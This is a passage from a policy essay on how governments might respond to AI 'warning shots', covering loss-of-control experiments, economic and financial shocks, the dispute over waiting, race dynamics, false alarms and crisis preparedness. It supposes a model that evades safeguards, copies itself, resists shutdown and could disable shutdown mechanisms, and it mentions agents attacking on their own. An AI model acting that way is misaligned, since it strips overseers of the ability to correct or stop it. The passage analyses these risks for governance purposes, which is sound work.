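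The equivalent for AI would be an experiment on an isolated network in which a model got around its safeguards, copied itself to other machines and resisted every attempt to shut it down. Scientists in rival countries could repeat the experiment if they had the model. The remedy would be to limit systems that behave this way, which would address loss of control. The developer might instead train the model to stop behaving this way in that particular experiment and declare the problem solved. Public alarm can also spread to the wrong technology. AI Impacts lists Dolly the sheep, who was cloned but not genetically modified, among the events that preceded growing European opposition to genetically modified food.

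### An economic shock

A sudden loss of office jobs would give millions of voters a personal reason to want limits on AI. They would blame the developers and the employers who replaced them. Governments would probably offer income support, tax AI companies or restrict dismissals. But a law that slowed the use of AI in offices would leave developers free to build stronger models, unless lost sales reduced their investment.

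A financial crash would bring different remedies. If AI trading programs caused it, regulators would limit those programs. Chatham House notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to shocks caused by AI. If the crash happened because investors lost faith in AI companies, progress might slow for lack of money, and governments might then be reluctant to impose new costs on a struggling industry.

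Of these examples, an attack or a crash would meet more of the five conditions, but the obvious remedies would mostly concern criminals, jobs or banks. Tests, documents and experiments could provide direct evidence of a risk of loss of control, but they would do no harm abroad and would give rival governments little immediate reason to cooperate. The main exception is an attack that AI agents launched by themselves, if investigators could prove that they did.

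### The dispute over waiting

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She expects AI capabilities to advance extremely fast over the following six months and is not sure that another warning will come before it is too late. If none does, the first obvious disaster could be one from which societies cannot recover.

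Chatham House argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only during a crisis, though it doesn't want one. It says competition between states and the power of private companies now block almost every other route to such rules. Some people who fear AI go further and say they hope for a limited disaster.

Critics of this view reply that governments don't always need deaths to understand a danger. Officials grasped what nuclear weapons could do before the first one exploded. A leader who understood that superintelligence would threaten everyone might treat it as seriously as a possible war. These critics argue that most people who ignore the danger haven't followed the subject, and that better information could change that.

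The nuclear example supports the first half of this argument better than the second, because understanding that a technology is powerful can make a government want it more. The American government understood the physicists' warnings and responded by building the bomb, and it offered the Baruch Plan only after using it.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Andrea Miotti, a campaigner against superintelligence, argues that governments should prohibit it now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Two months before the September warnings, Chesterman and Hall had urged governments to begin building an international AI agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). An agency would require less of governments than a prohibition, and a later treaty could build on it.

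Acting now doesn't mean giving up the chance to act after a warning. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a warning comes in time, and a 50% chance that governments would then respond well. Waiting succeeds 30% of the time. If campaigners also have a 20% chance of getting adequate limits now, and a failed attempt leaves the later chances unchanged, the total is

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%.

The figures are invented, but trying early is worthwhile unless failure makes later success much less likely. That could happen if a badly designed law discredited the idea, or if legislators passed something weak and considered the issue settled.

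### Shocks that speed up the race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little more than send radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress had created NASA and approved large sums for science education. The government also sped up its missile programmes, partly because many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief that satellite photographs later disproved.

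AI has already had events of this kind. After AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and people in Washington mostly concluded that the United States had to move faster.

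The same event can lead to restraint or to a race. Generals may want a model that breaks into well-defended computers on command, but a model that does so without being told to is much less attractive because its owner could be the next victim. People who publicise a dangerous ability would do well to show how poorly its developer controlled it, and to leave out details that would help a competitor reproduce it. This may still not work if each government believes its own engineers would be more careful.

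### The cost of false alarms

In 1976, after a soldier at a New Jersey army base died of swine flu, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them a rare paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme. The episode embarrassed health officials for years. OpenAI had a milder embarrassment in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Sceptics still bring this up when a company calls a new model dangerous.

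False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose that one new model in 50 is truly dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Only about one in six flagged models would be dangerous. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flagged the model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to about 62%. Institutes should therefore repeat a test, with different methods and different people, before they announce an alarming result. A second test takes time, which is a problem if the model is already spreading.

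### What to prepare beforehand

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident. People improvising a response would have to settle who is in charge while the damage was spreading.

Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. Its model is the Montreal Protocol's amendment on HFCs, which American officials had drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. Governments could also agree which events would cross a "red line" and how each government would respond. They need private channels for talking in the first hours of a crisis, and joint teams to establish the cause, since Covid-19 showed how much damage a dispute over blame can do. They could run exercises to find out who lacks the authority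 to act.

Each government could pass a domestic law granting emergency powers that begin automatically under stated conditions and let officials demand a company's records or temporarily stop a system. Courts would have to supervise these powers so that a government couldn't use a minor incident to take control of a company it disliked. Chatham House also wants developers to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. These would help with today's models, but nobody should rely on them to stop a system that can disable them.

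Some drafting has begun. American legislators can choose between Sanders and Casar's bill and Amodei's principles, and researchers have written a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. A proposal also needs people who can get it to a minister quickly. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that organisations with refined proposals and existing relationships have disproportionate influence on laws passed after a crisis, and finds very little research on how AI researchers should prepare for that.

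A proposal that is ready when a disaster happens can also be the wrong one. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, and legislators had little time to ask which of those powers would have prevented the attacks. After an AI disaster, lobbyists will likewise offer the proposals they already have, from bans on Chinese models to subsidies for American ones.

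People who worry mainly about loss of control should write proposals that also suit a crisis caused by misuse. A bill drafted for the aftermath of a cyberattack could require outside evaluators to examine a powerful model, and the security around it, before its developer uses it internally. That would make the model harder for criminals to steal and give outsiders a chance to notice if the model itself was the threat.
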